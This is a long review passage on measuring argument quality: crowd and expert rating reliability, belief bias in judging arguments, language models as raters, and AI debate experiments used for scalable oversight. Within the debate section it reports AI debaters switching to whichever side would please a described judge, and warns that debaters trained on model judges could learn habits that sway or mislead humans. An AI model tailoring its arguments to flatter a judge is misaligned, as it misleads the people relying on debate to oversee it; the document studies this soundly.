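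Although nobody has compared the trial with the date, the model can now predict that the trial would win with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If people then compared the two and split evenly, a single scale of strength would not describe their choices well. They might be using different standards for different pairs.

With real data, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. An argument that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite strength, so Gienapp and colleagues added an imaginary argument that has one win and one loss against every real one. Raters sometimes see no difference between two arguments, so the model allows ties. It multiplies the opponent's strength in the formula by a number θ of at least 1 and assigns the leftover probability to a tie. If θ is 1.5, an argument twice as strong as its opponent wins 57% of the time, loses 25%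 and ties 18%.

Habernal and Gurevych had instead computed their scores with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Gienapp and colleagues object that circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can distort its results. Habernal and Gurevych avoided this by removing the circles first, which assumes that arguments have a strict order of convincingness.

### Comparing fewer pairs

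The main drawback of comparing arguments in pairs is the number of comparisons. A set of 64 arguments contains 2,016 possible pairs. Gienapp and colleagues collected judgments on only some pairs, because the Bradley-Terry model can predict the results for the rest.

One project divided the arguments on each topic into eight groups and arranged the groups in a ring. Workers compared each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. On a topic with 64 arguments, each argument is compared with 23 others, 7 in its own group and 16 in the neighbouring groups, which makes 736 comparisons in total. The project collected 41,859 comparisons of 1,271 arguments across 20 topics and three kinds of quality (logic, style and usefulness in a debate) for about $806.

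Gienapp and colleagues report that their design needs 93% fewer votes than that of Habernal and Gurevych, who collected five votes on every pair. Sampling reduced the number of pairs to 34% of the total, and the rest of the reduction came from collecting one vote per pair instead of five.

Researchers tested how much accuracy is lost with fewer votes by discarding most of the votes in Habernal and Gurevych's data. With 23 single-vote comparisons per argument, the new scores correlated at 0.92 with the scores from the full data. With 11 comparisons, the correlation was 0.82. For a fixed number of votes, comparing new pairs worked slightly better than collecting second opinions on old ones. The benchmark was the crowd's own verdict, so the result shows that a small number of votes can reproduce the verdict of a large number, but not whether that verdict was right.

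Because only one worker judged each pair, nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, point out that quality control relied instead on requiring each worker to have an approval rate of at least 95% on previous tasks.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging can turn very noisy ratings into fairly stable scores, so the ratings by Gretz and colleagues may still be useful despite a kappa of 0.12. Suppose that 12% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between arguments and 88% comes from independent errors. Averaging ten ratings of each argument leaves the first part at 0.12 but divides the second by ten, to 0.088. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.088), or about 0.58.

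The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters has reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average, if r = 0.12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 66 | 0.90 |

Using kappa as *r* is only illustrative, because kappa is not a share of variation and it falls when raters differ in strictness, which may matter little once several raters' answers are combined. Even so, when Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

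Other projects show the same improvement, but the formula fits their results less closely. Toledo and colleagues compared two groups of at least seven raters and found a correlation of 0.53, while the formula gives 0.44 for seven raters with a starting value of 0.10. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, asked workers whether a comment matched a short summary point. Kappa was 0.38 between individuals and 0.63 between the majority verdicts of two groups of seven. The formula predicts 0.81 for groups of that size. Some loss is expected because a majority verdict ignores how close each vote was.

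The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, and averaging does not remove errors they share. Suppose that half of the 12% reflects real quality and half a common liking for polished prose. The average of ten raters' scores would still have a reliability of 0.58, but only 29% (0.06 / 0.208) of the variation in that average would reflect quality. With thousands of raters, reliability would approach 1, but half of the variation would still reflect the liking for polished prose.

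Crowd workers may also share a preference for longer arguments. Toledo and colleagues found that picking the longer argument matches the crowd's choice in 76% of the clearer pairs collected by Habernal and Gurevych. In their own pairs, where the two lengths differed by no more than 20%, it matched only 55% of the time. Habernal and Gurevych's workers often explained that they preferred the argument with more information, which is reasonable if the extra information is relevant. But one can't tell from the scores alone whether workers rewarded content or length.

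### What the checks can show

For their pairwise task, Toledo and colleagues included hidden test questions about quality itself. These questions had no known answers, so the researchers first used pairs with very different yes/no scores, and later used pairs on which at least 90% of workers had chosen the same winner. They discarded the judgments of anyone who failed 30% or more of the test questions. This removes people who click at random, but also people who honestly and repeatedly disagree with the majority, so it raises agreement whether or not the majority is right.

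Researchers can repeat a task to check whether crowd judgments are stable. Toledo and colleagues had the crowd judge 500 pairs of arguments again several months later, and the share of votes for the first argument in each pair correlated at 0.81 with the original share. These pairs were relatively easy to judge because the researchers had already dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% of workers agreed.

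They also checked whether the choices were consistent with one another. The crowd's preferences formed a clear order in 96.2% of 892 sets of three arguments. Coin flips would do so in 75%, so the choices were not random, but a crowd that always chose the longer argument would score 100%.

If yes/no scoring and direct comparison give the same result, that result doesn't depend on one way of asking. The argument with the higher yes/no score won the direct comparison in 75% of Toledo and colleagues' pairs, and in 84% of those whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Gretz and colleagues found the same pattern with weighted scores. In their data, the two methods agreed on 66% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.25 or less, and on every pair with a gap above 0.75, though fewer than 1% of pairs had a gap that large. A small difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that one argument is stronger.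 Crowd workers supplied both sets of judgments, so any bias they share could also make the methods agree.

Crowd scores can be checked against the ratings of experts, who may have different biases. Gretz and colleagues had three experts rate 100 arguments on ten dimensions of quality without seeing the crowd's scores. On every dimension, the experts gave higher ratings on average to arguments that the crowd had scored higher. This is encouraging, but the experts had worked extensively on related tasks for the same research team and may have adopted its idea of a good argument.

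Experts can also be a poor standard for checking individual crowd judgments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asked two experts which of two legal arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%), while random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. If a crowd worker disagreed with one of these experts about a pair, it would be hard to tell who was wrong.

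### Open crowds and selected raters

In *Benchmark evaluation for tasks with highly subjective crowdsourced annotations*, Mestre, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested whether better raters would agree with each other more. Raters read pairs of sentences from televised US presidential and vice-presidential debates and decided whether one sentence supported the other, attacked it or did neither. This task differs from rating quality, but it also requires people to interpret arguments.

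One group was an open crowd under strict controls. Of the 287 people who tried the task, 104 passed. Participants had to keep answering at least 80% of the test questions correctly and spend at least 90 seconds on each page. The system also dismissed anyone who chose "support" more than 60% of the time or "attack" more than 35% of the time. The other group was eight experienced raters employed by the crowdsourcing company. Each of their judgments cost twice as much. They had no test questions but received several rounds of feedback.

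The selected raters were no more consistent than the open crowd. In both groups, raters agreed unanimously on about 59% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.24 for the open crowd and 0.16 for the selected group. One member of the selected group disagreed with the others unusually often, and excluding that person raised the group's alpha to 0.21.

Mestre and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these alphas. Including the 103 test questions, which many more people had answered, raised the open crowd's alpha from 0.24 to 0.43. The percentages aren't fully comparable either, because the open crowd gave extra votes on disputed pairs, and more voters have more chances to disagree. The study gives little reason to expect experienced raters to agree much better, though these problems mean it doesn't show that selecting raters is worthless.

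Setting a stricter threshold on the test questions also barely changed how much workers agreed. When the researchers kept only open-crowd workers who had answered at least 95% of the test questions correctly, alpha on the remaining pairs was 0.23, practically the same as with the 80% threshold.

Feedback revealed that in early trials the selected raters had wrongly marked "thank you" as support for an argument, and the transcript's note that two people were talking at once as an attack. They were judging how the candidates treated each other instead of what they argued, and the judge of a heated debate could make the same mistake.

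### Can language models serve as raters?

Language models are cheaper than crowd workers and far more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues had two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, score arguments that three experts had already rated. They also collected ratings from students. Agreement (alpha) was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students, but as high as 0.99 among three runs of PaLM 2.

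That 0.99 is not really comparable with the human figures, because three runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question three times than like three people. In the same study, adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, but a group's alpha tends to rise when it gains five members who nearly always agree with one another. Adding just one PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37.

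Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared models with people using only arguments on which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. PaLM 2's agreement with people reached 0.71 on some dimensions. The arguments with unanimous scores were presumably the easiest, so the result is weak evidence about arguments that divide people.

Ocampo and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models with publicly available weights the same pairs of arguments that Gienapp and colleagues had given to crowd workers, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into scores. The scores from the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a correlation of about 0.47 with the human scores. It gave the same answer as the human worker on 53% of pairs, compared with 36% for random guesses among "A", "B" and "tie".

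The paper describes this as moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.493. But random guessing should give a kappa close to 0, and the paper reports 0.286 for it, so these values can't be compared with ordinary kappas. If chance agreement is 36%, the usual formula gives a kappa of about 0.27 for the best model.

Raw agreement can be misleading, as the results for some of the weaker models show. One model with 22 billion parameters matched the human choice on about 43% of pairs, but its scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human scores. It tended to choose the second argument, which humans chose about 40% of the time.

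Even the 53% figure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often a second crowd worker would have matched the first. The best model was nearly as good as another person if two people would have agreed on only 55% of the pairs, but far worse if they would have agreed on 80%. The strongest models available in 2026 are also well ahead of the ones tested and might do better.

Studies of this kind usually treat human ratings as the correct answers. For example, *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) gives models the same guidelines as the human raters and defines accuracy as the share of model ratings that exactly match the human ones. A model would therefore score higher by reproducing the raters' mistakes and lower by correctly marking down an argument for a flaw they had overlooked.

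Models may also have preferences that people don't share. In the study of legal arguments, models acting as judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither human expert ranked GPT-4o last, though the models and both experts favoured GPT-5.1. Where model and human preferences differ, a debater trained to persuade a model could learn habits that have no effect on human judges or even put them off.

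## Why do raters disagree about arguments on contested questions?

Suppose three people read an argument for a car ban, based on a city centre where closing the streets to cars halved traffic injuries while shops earned as much as before. All three give the argument a low mark, but for different reasons. Dana skimmed it and thought injuries had doubled. Omar has always opposed the ban and assumes any argument for it must be poor. Ruth read it carefully and believes the figures, but doesn't think fewer injuries justify stopping people from driving where they like.

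The three marks look the same in a dataset, so a researcher can't tell from them why each rater chose that mark. Dana made a mistake and would correct it on a second reading. Omar's mark mostly reflects what he already believed about the ban. Ruth's depends on her values, and better evidence about injuries might never change it. A researcher who knew this would want to discard Dana's mark, correct for Omar's belief and perhaps keep Ruth's mark as it is.

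### Carelessness and misreading

Careless raters are common in online studies. When Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues asked people to rate political arguments for *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), 34 of 187 failed attention checks, which test whether a person is reading at all.

Removing careless raters still leaves plenty of disagreement. Even Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts, who were careful, often gave the same argument different scores. Sometimes the text is ambiguous, like the possibly sarcastic forum post in Ng and colleagues' project.

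### How belief affects ratings of evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested how people with strong opinions read evidence on both sides of an issue. The researchers chose 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it from a group of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

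The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. After reading everything, supporters reported favouring the death penalty more than before, and opponents reported opposing it more. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can push people further apart.

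The students at first gave unwelcome findings some weight. When opponents of the death penalty had read only the result that it deters murder, they reported moving 0.4 points towards supporting it. After they had also read about the study's methods, the criticisms and the replies, they reported that the study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. The extra detail seems to have given them something to object to. This fits two later experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), where people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

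It is less clear that people do this to protect a view they are attached to. *Reasoning about climate change* found no distinctive support for the theory that people use extra thinking time to defend their own side. For arguments against the climate consensus, the results fitted a simpler account, that people accept whatever coheres with what they already believe. Neither account explained the results for arguments supporting the consensus.

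Later research confirms the skewed ratings but not the general claim that people move apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the congenial study 3.2 points above the other, and opponents 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original. But everyone in the original had read both studies, so Lord and colleagues could not isolate the effect of either one. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. (A later correction note, *Errata*, lists eight mistakes in their paper, none of which changes this finding.)

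Other studies found similar results. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, but the polarisation they observed was in self-reported attitude change, which is not a direct measure. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation happens, but infrequently. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that made people believe the falsehood more strongly.

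A person can call an argument bad and still move towards its conclusion. Researchers need to collect quality ratings and measure changes of mind to detect both this movement and the bias in the ratings.

### How much belief matters compared with quality

Lord and colleagues did not vary the quality of the evidence, so their experiment can't show whether quality matters less than belief. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) reports three experiments that varied both quality and belief, using short political arguments like those on social media.

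The study covered ten topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and each participant saw eight of them. Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, first rated a claim on each topic from "extremely false" to "extremely true", then rated the quality of one argument for or against each claim. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of the US gun homicide rate with the average of 22 other rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In a pretest, 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

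Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but they preferred arguments they agreed with by a larger margin. Hedrih (2025) wrote in a news report, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, that the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues put the ratio at about 2.5 in their own summary of the earlier work.

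Asking people for their opinions first might suggest that those opinions should count when they rate the arguments. So in the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were the same.

The third experiment, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, compared two kinds of bad argument. Authority-based arguments relied on a well-known person's endorsement. Inconsistent arguments mixed evidence for the conclusion with evidence against it. Participants rated good arguments highest and, surprisingly, inconsistent arguments above authority-based ones.

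Deans-Browne and colleagues also used these three types in a 2024 study. They analysed ratings from 152 people, each of whom scored eight 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. For each step along the seven-point belief scale, ratings rose by an average of about 0.325 points for congenial arguments and fell by the same amount for uncongenial ones. Over all six steps, the change is about 1.95 points.

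The same laboratory repeated the comparison with 112 people in Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. This time the slope was only 0.20, which gives a belief effect of 1.2 points.

| Study | Comparison | Effect of quality | Largest effect of belief | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
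| Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2024 | Good or authority-based | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2024 | Good or inconsistent | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025 | Good or inconsistent | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.8 |

The ratios depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. The effect of belief is the difference between someone who finds a claim extremely false and someone who finds it extremely true. For two people only two steps apart on that scale, the slope from the 2024 study predicts a difference of 0.65 points, which is smaller than either effect of quality in that study. They would have to be about four and a half steps apart for belief to matter as much as the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. Similarly, the effect of quality depends on how bad the bad arguments were. If the researchers had used gibberish, quality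 would surely have mattered more than belief.

So belief matters more than quality when people with opposite and extreme views read these particular arguments. Those people may well matter most on a contested question, but the result doesn't show how people read in general.

### Replications and complications

FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one successful replication in its entry on Deans-Browne and Singmann's paper, but that replication is the 2024 paper by the same laboratory, so it isn't independent. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, a conference poster by Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), extends the finding to 840 British adults and arguments about immigration, but it isn't independent either.

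Older, independent studies found that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of arguments better than the arguments' strength did. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe one by Stanovich and West (1997), in which people judged one-sentence arguments from a dialogue and eight philosophers confirmed which ones were strong. Thompson and Evans (2012) found the same pattern. By contrast, Martire and colleagues (2020) found that people with implausible beliefs are still sensitive to the quality of evidence, although the evidence persuaded them more than it persuaded others.

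Researchers also disagree about whether strong beliefs make it harder to tell a good argument from a bad one. In both the 2024 and 2025 studies, the gap between ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same whatever people believed. Readers seemed to rate arguments they agreed with more highly overall, but still marked them down for flaws as usual. But Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, reduced ratings to "strong" or "weak" and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They suggest that the two methods of analysis make different assumptions about the shape of the relationship, so the question remains open.

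The source of the bonus is also unclear. The 2025 study tested whether a congenial argument reminds readers of other facts they know, which they then mistake for part of the argument. If so, readers given a surprise memory test should have "recognised" congenial statements they had never read. Beliefs did not affect memory in the same way for all the arguments, and the researchers concluded that people may rely on their beliefs only when the memory task is hard.

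### Is it irrational?

A judge who already has good reasons for a belief shouldn't abandon it because of one argument. Probability theory can be used to work out how much the argument should change the judge's confidence.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a claim. The odds in its favour are then 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. The judge meets a counter-argument whose evidence favours the other side 4 to 1, which means that one would be four times as likely to find such evidence if the claim were false as if it were true. Bayes' rule says

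odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then reads an argument that favours the other side 4 to 1. The new odds are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, so the judge should now be 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% sure. A judge who started at 50% should end at 20%. The two judges disagree about the claim before and after reading the argument, but they can agree on how strongly it favours the other side.

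So a judge can legitimately keep the belief, but it is a mistake to call the argument weak because one still rejects its conclusion. Suppose the 90% judge treats the argument as favouring the other side by only 1.2 to 1. The judge then ends at 88% instead of 69%. The gap widens if a second, independent argument of the same strength follows. A judge who weighs both correctly drops to 36% and changes sides, while one who marks both down is still 86% sure. A judge who does this every time will move very slowly, even when the other side has many good arguments.

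Traditional research on belief bias contrasts logic with belief, so it counts any influence of belief as an error. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, consider this contrast unnecessary in theories that extend logic to uncertain beliefs. In the example above, a judge would make an error by ignoring the 90% starting point.

### When a conclusion counts against its source

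Some psychologists go further and defend the lower ratings too. Koehler argued in 1993 that an implausible conclusion is evidence against its source. A reading of 40°C on a snowy day, for example, is a reason to doubt the thermometer. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge this defence and cite Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 Bayesian model, in which prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems.

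Suppose the counter-argument rests on a study, and the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that its method is sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is right half the time. Overall, the study has an 80% chance of being right, which gives the 4 to 1 odds.

The judge is 90% sure of the claim, and the study contradicts it. A sound study had only a 10% chance of doing that, while an unsound one had a 50% chance. The probability that the method is sound is now

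(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 = 23%

If the study had supported the claim, the same calculation would have given 73%. So a judge who reasons perfectly may think much worse of a method when it gives an unwelcome result. The students in Lord and colleagues' experiment could have been doing this when they rated how well the two studies were done.

Even with this defence, the judge's belief in the claim must fall to 69%, because the 4 to 1 already allows for the possibility that the study is unsound. A judge who first lowers the chance of a sound method to 23%, and then uses that figure to weigh the study, ends with a belief of 85%. This mistake uses the same prior belief twice, and would be easy to make without noticing.

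Doubts about a source also matter less when readers can examine the reasoning. For example, whether an argument is circular doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true. In the 2025 experiment, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which someone can do without believing the conclusion.

It is hard to find a case where belief has no legitimate role. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Participants on each side preferred the version that ended with their own conclusion. Hedrih takes this as confirmation that the ratings came from prior beliefs and not from the arguments. The result does show that belief mattered, but it doesn't show that the participants were irrational.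 Someone who accepts the left-leaning sentences and doubts the others will find more credible support for the left-leaning conclusion. A cogent argument is usually defined as one that has acceptable premises, among other things, so that person should prefer the version with that conclusion.

The more serious problem for AI debate is that the defence applies equally to people whose beliefs are false. A judge who is 90% sure of something untrue, and who applies Bayes' rule correctly, will trust an honest source less for contradicting it. Averaging the verdicts of a panel of such judges would not help, because they would share the same doubts.

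### Different values and different standards

More evidence should eventually persuade Omar if the ban does reduce injuries at no cost to shops. Ruth already accepts that it does, but objects that the argument leaves out something she cares about. Another rater might share all of Ruth's values but want more evidence than a six-month trial before calling any argument strong. Ruth and this rater both disagree with the majority without having misread anything or assumed the conclusion.

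*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues that people can reach several valid assessments of the same argument, so such disagreements should be kept as data. Datasets should include each rater's answer, with some information about the rater, and models should learn to predict the range of answers instead of the average.

An average rating can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose five drivers give an argument 1 out of 5 and five cyclists give it 5. The average is 3, the same as for an argument that all ten find mediocre. A majority vote is worse for small groups because it can leave out their view. The review adds that a minority view may later become the majority view, so a model trained only on majority verdicts may quickly become outdated.

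Most existing datasets don't allow this kind of analysis. Of the 103 datasets that the review covers, only 24 include individual ratings, and the review considers 14 of those relevant to the approach. The creators of 45 datasets give no information about the raters, and only three datasets record raters' political views. The creators of three others excluded raters for being inconsistent with their peers, which the review criticises for treating diversity as an error.

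The review also examines how much ratings depend on who gives them. Three experts, a group of students and a crowd had all scored the 304 arguments from Wachsmuth and colleagues' study. The experts' average scores for overall quality differed from the students' by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3. This gap is large, but it could come from differences in strictness, experience or care as well as in values. Raters also disagreed a good deal within each group, so group membership would explain only part of the disagreement.

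Raters may also disagree because some of them are simply wrong. A person who gives a circular argument full marks for logic because he likes the conclusion has made an error, not offered another perspective on logic. A model trained to reproduce his rating will learn his bias. The review's discussion of limitations lists errors and ambiguous texts as further causes of disagreement, and acknowledges that its comparison of groups doesn't separate them from legitimate differences. The review takes the low agreement among the experts as a clear sign of subjectivity, but vague definitions would lower their agreement too.

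One way to tell a difference in standards from a bias is to check whether the rater applies the same standard to both sides. If Ruth really cares about people's freedom to drive, she should mark down any argument that ignores it, including arguments for policies she likes. If Omar thinks six months is too short for a trial, he should make the same objection to a six-month trial in which closing the centre hurt shops. A standard that a rater applies to both sides is worth recording. If the rater applies it to only one side, they may still have a point about a particular argument, but the stated reason can't fully explain the rating.

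Keeping every view is harder in AI debate than in a dataset, because the judge has to pick a winner. Developers could record that 60% of judges preferred one side and reward the debaters accordingly, but they would still have to decide whose votes to count. The review makes a similar point about datasets, where the choice of raters determines whose views a model represents.

### Scoring a judge when no answer is correct

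Without ground truth, experimenters can't calculate a judge's accuracy. They can still test for specific faults.

Consistency is the easiest thing to measure. An experimenter shows a judge the same debate again after a few weeks, or rewords the question without changing its meaning, and counts how often the verdict stays the same. Judges will score badly if their verdicts depend on mood or chance, but a judge who favours tougher punishment in every debate about crime, whatever the debaters say, will get a perfect score.

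Another test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as which debater's speech appears first, and count how many verdicts flip. That count should be compared with how many flip when the judge sees the same debates again unchanged. If a judge flips on 15 of 100 debates when the order changes, but also on 10 of 100 when nothing changes, the order probably accounts for only about five. The experimenter also has to be sure that the change is irrelevant, since lengthening a speech, for instance, may add information.

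An experimenter can test a judge's fairness by putting the same flaw into arguments for both sides and comparing how heavily the judge penalises it. Participants in the 2024 study were surprisingly fair by this measure, taking off about as much for a bad argument whether or not they agreed with it. But they unfairly gave arguments they agreed with higher marks to begin with. A fairness test should therefore also compare the marks for equally good arguments on both sides. Such arguments are hard to find on a contested question, because the people who match them have opinions too. Mirrored arguments built from the same sentences partly solve this problem.

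The Bayesian example suggests a further check. An experimenter can ask a judge for three numbers: how sure they were before the argument, how strongly the argument favours the other side, and how sure they are now. A judge who answers 90%, 4 to 1 and 88% is inconsistent, because the first two answers imply 69%. This check requires no ground truth, but many people would find it hard to express an argument's strength as odds, and an inconsistent answer might only show that they misunderstood the question.

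A judge who ignores the debate completely could still give consistent verdicts and be unaffected by irrelevant changes. Experimenters also need to make changes that should matter, such as replacing a debater's evidence with a restatement of the claim. If the judge's confidence doesn't change, the judge isn't using the arguments.

### An experiment on subjective questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes AI debates on questions without a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates, and GPT-5-chat separately compared individual arguments. The experiment shows how some of these tests work in practice, but because both judges were language models, it is not direct evidence about human judges.

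The researchers began with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The same four models then debated each other. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a debater as someone likely to disagree with the debater's own view, and let the debater choose a side. The debaters often switched to the side that would please this judge, but rarely switched when they had no description. The judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described.

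The results show why a judge's consistency is hard to interpret. The judge tended to choose the same answer when different debaters argued the same question. Agreement was 85.9% when debaters took turns, 84.5% when they wrote simultaneously, and 77.7% in consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs explain a substantial part of this consistency. They may be right, but the judge would also be consistent if one side had the better case, as seems likely in the easier moral dilemmas.

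The three percentages are also hard to compare because each question received 12 verdicts for debates in turns, 24 for simultaneous debates and 8 for consultancy. If agreement means the share of verdicts for the more common answer, a judge who flipped a coin would score about 61%, 58% and 64%. Consultancy has the highest coin-flip score but the lowest observed score, so the judge's choices do seem to have varied more there.

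When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. Carro and colleagues call this a bias in the judge, but even an ideal judge might have chosen the second debater more often, because that debater could answer the opponent's latest speech and had the last word. Simultaneous debates allow a cleaner test for bias, because the experimenter can swap the order of the speeches without making the exchange incoherent. The researchers ran these debates in both orders and averaged the results.

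Debaters won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge is also a language model, so it may share many of the debaters' opinions and may have rewarded conclusions it already accepted. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found this fault in other model judges, which rated bare assertions 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness when they agreed with them, and well-made opposing arguments only 1 or 2.

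Oddly, GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that debaters had made against their own beliefs, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. The better arguments may have lost, or the model that decided the debates may apply different standards from GPT-5-chat, which rated the arguments. Having the same judge do both would remove that difference. Measuring how much the judge followed its own opinions would also require asking for those opinions before the debate, which the researchers suggest for future work with human or model judges.

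## Can non-experts judge a debate about evidence they cannot see?

Experimenters need questions with known answers to measure a judge's accuracy. Most studies of debate with human judges have used questions about long stories that the debaters have read but the judge has seen only briefly or not at all. This information asymmetry lets the judge stand in for a non-expert.

The general design, in which non-experts try to match experts with the help of an unreliable source, originated outside debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions did much better than either the assistant or people working alone.

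### How the story test works

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is the collection of multiple-choice questions that these studies use. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers had read them in full. People with enough time answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but readers in a hurry could answer only about half. Debate experiments mostly use the collection's science-fiction stories. For each question, they keep only the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones.

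One question asks what an alien ship cares about most. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically make this demand. The opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

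Anyone with the story could search it for a mention of bounty hunters. A judge who sees only quotations can't, because no quotation can show that the rest of the story doesn't mention them. But if the story did, the first writer could prove it with one quotation, so failing to produce one is evidence that it doesn't. In consultancy, nobody would have raised the point unless the judge thought to ask.

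### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The first tests used people as debaters and let the judges see the story briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument came with one to three passages copied from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

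The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw the story alone, the story with the copied passages, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added and 71.7% with the arguments added too. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

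Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Accuracy did not differ significantly between workers who read the arguments and those who ignored them.

The two arguments on each question did not respond to each other, so the experiment left out much of what debate is supposed to offer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a counter-argument for each side. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds.

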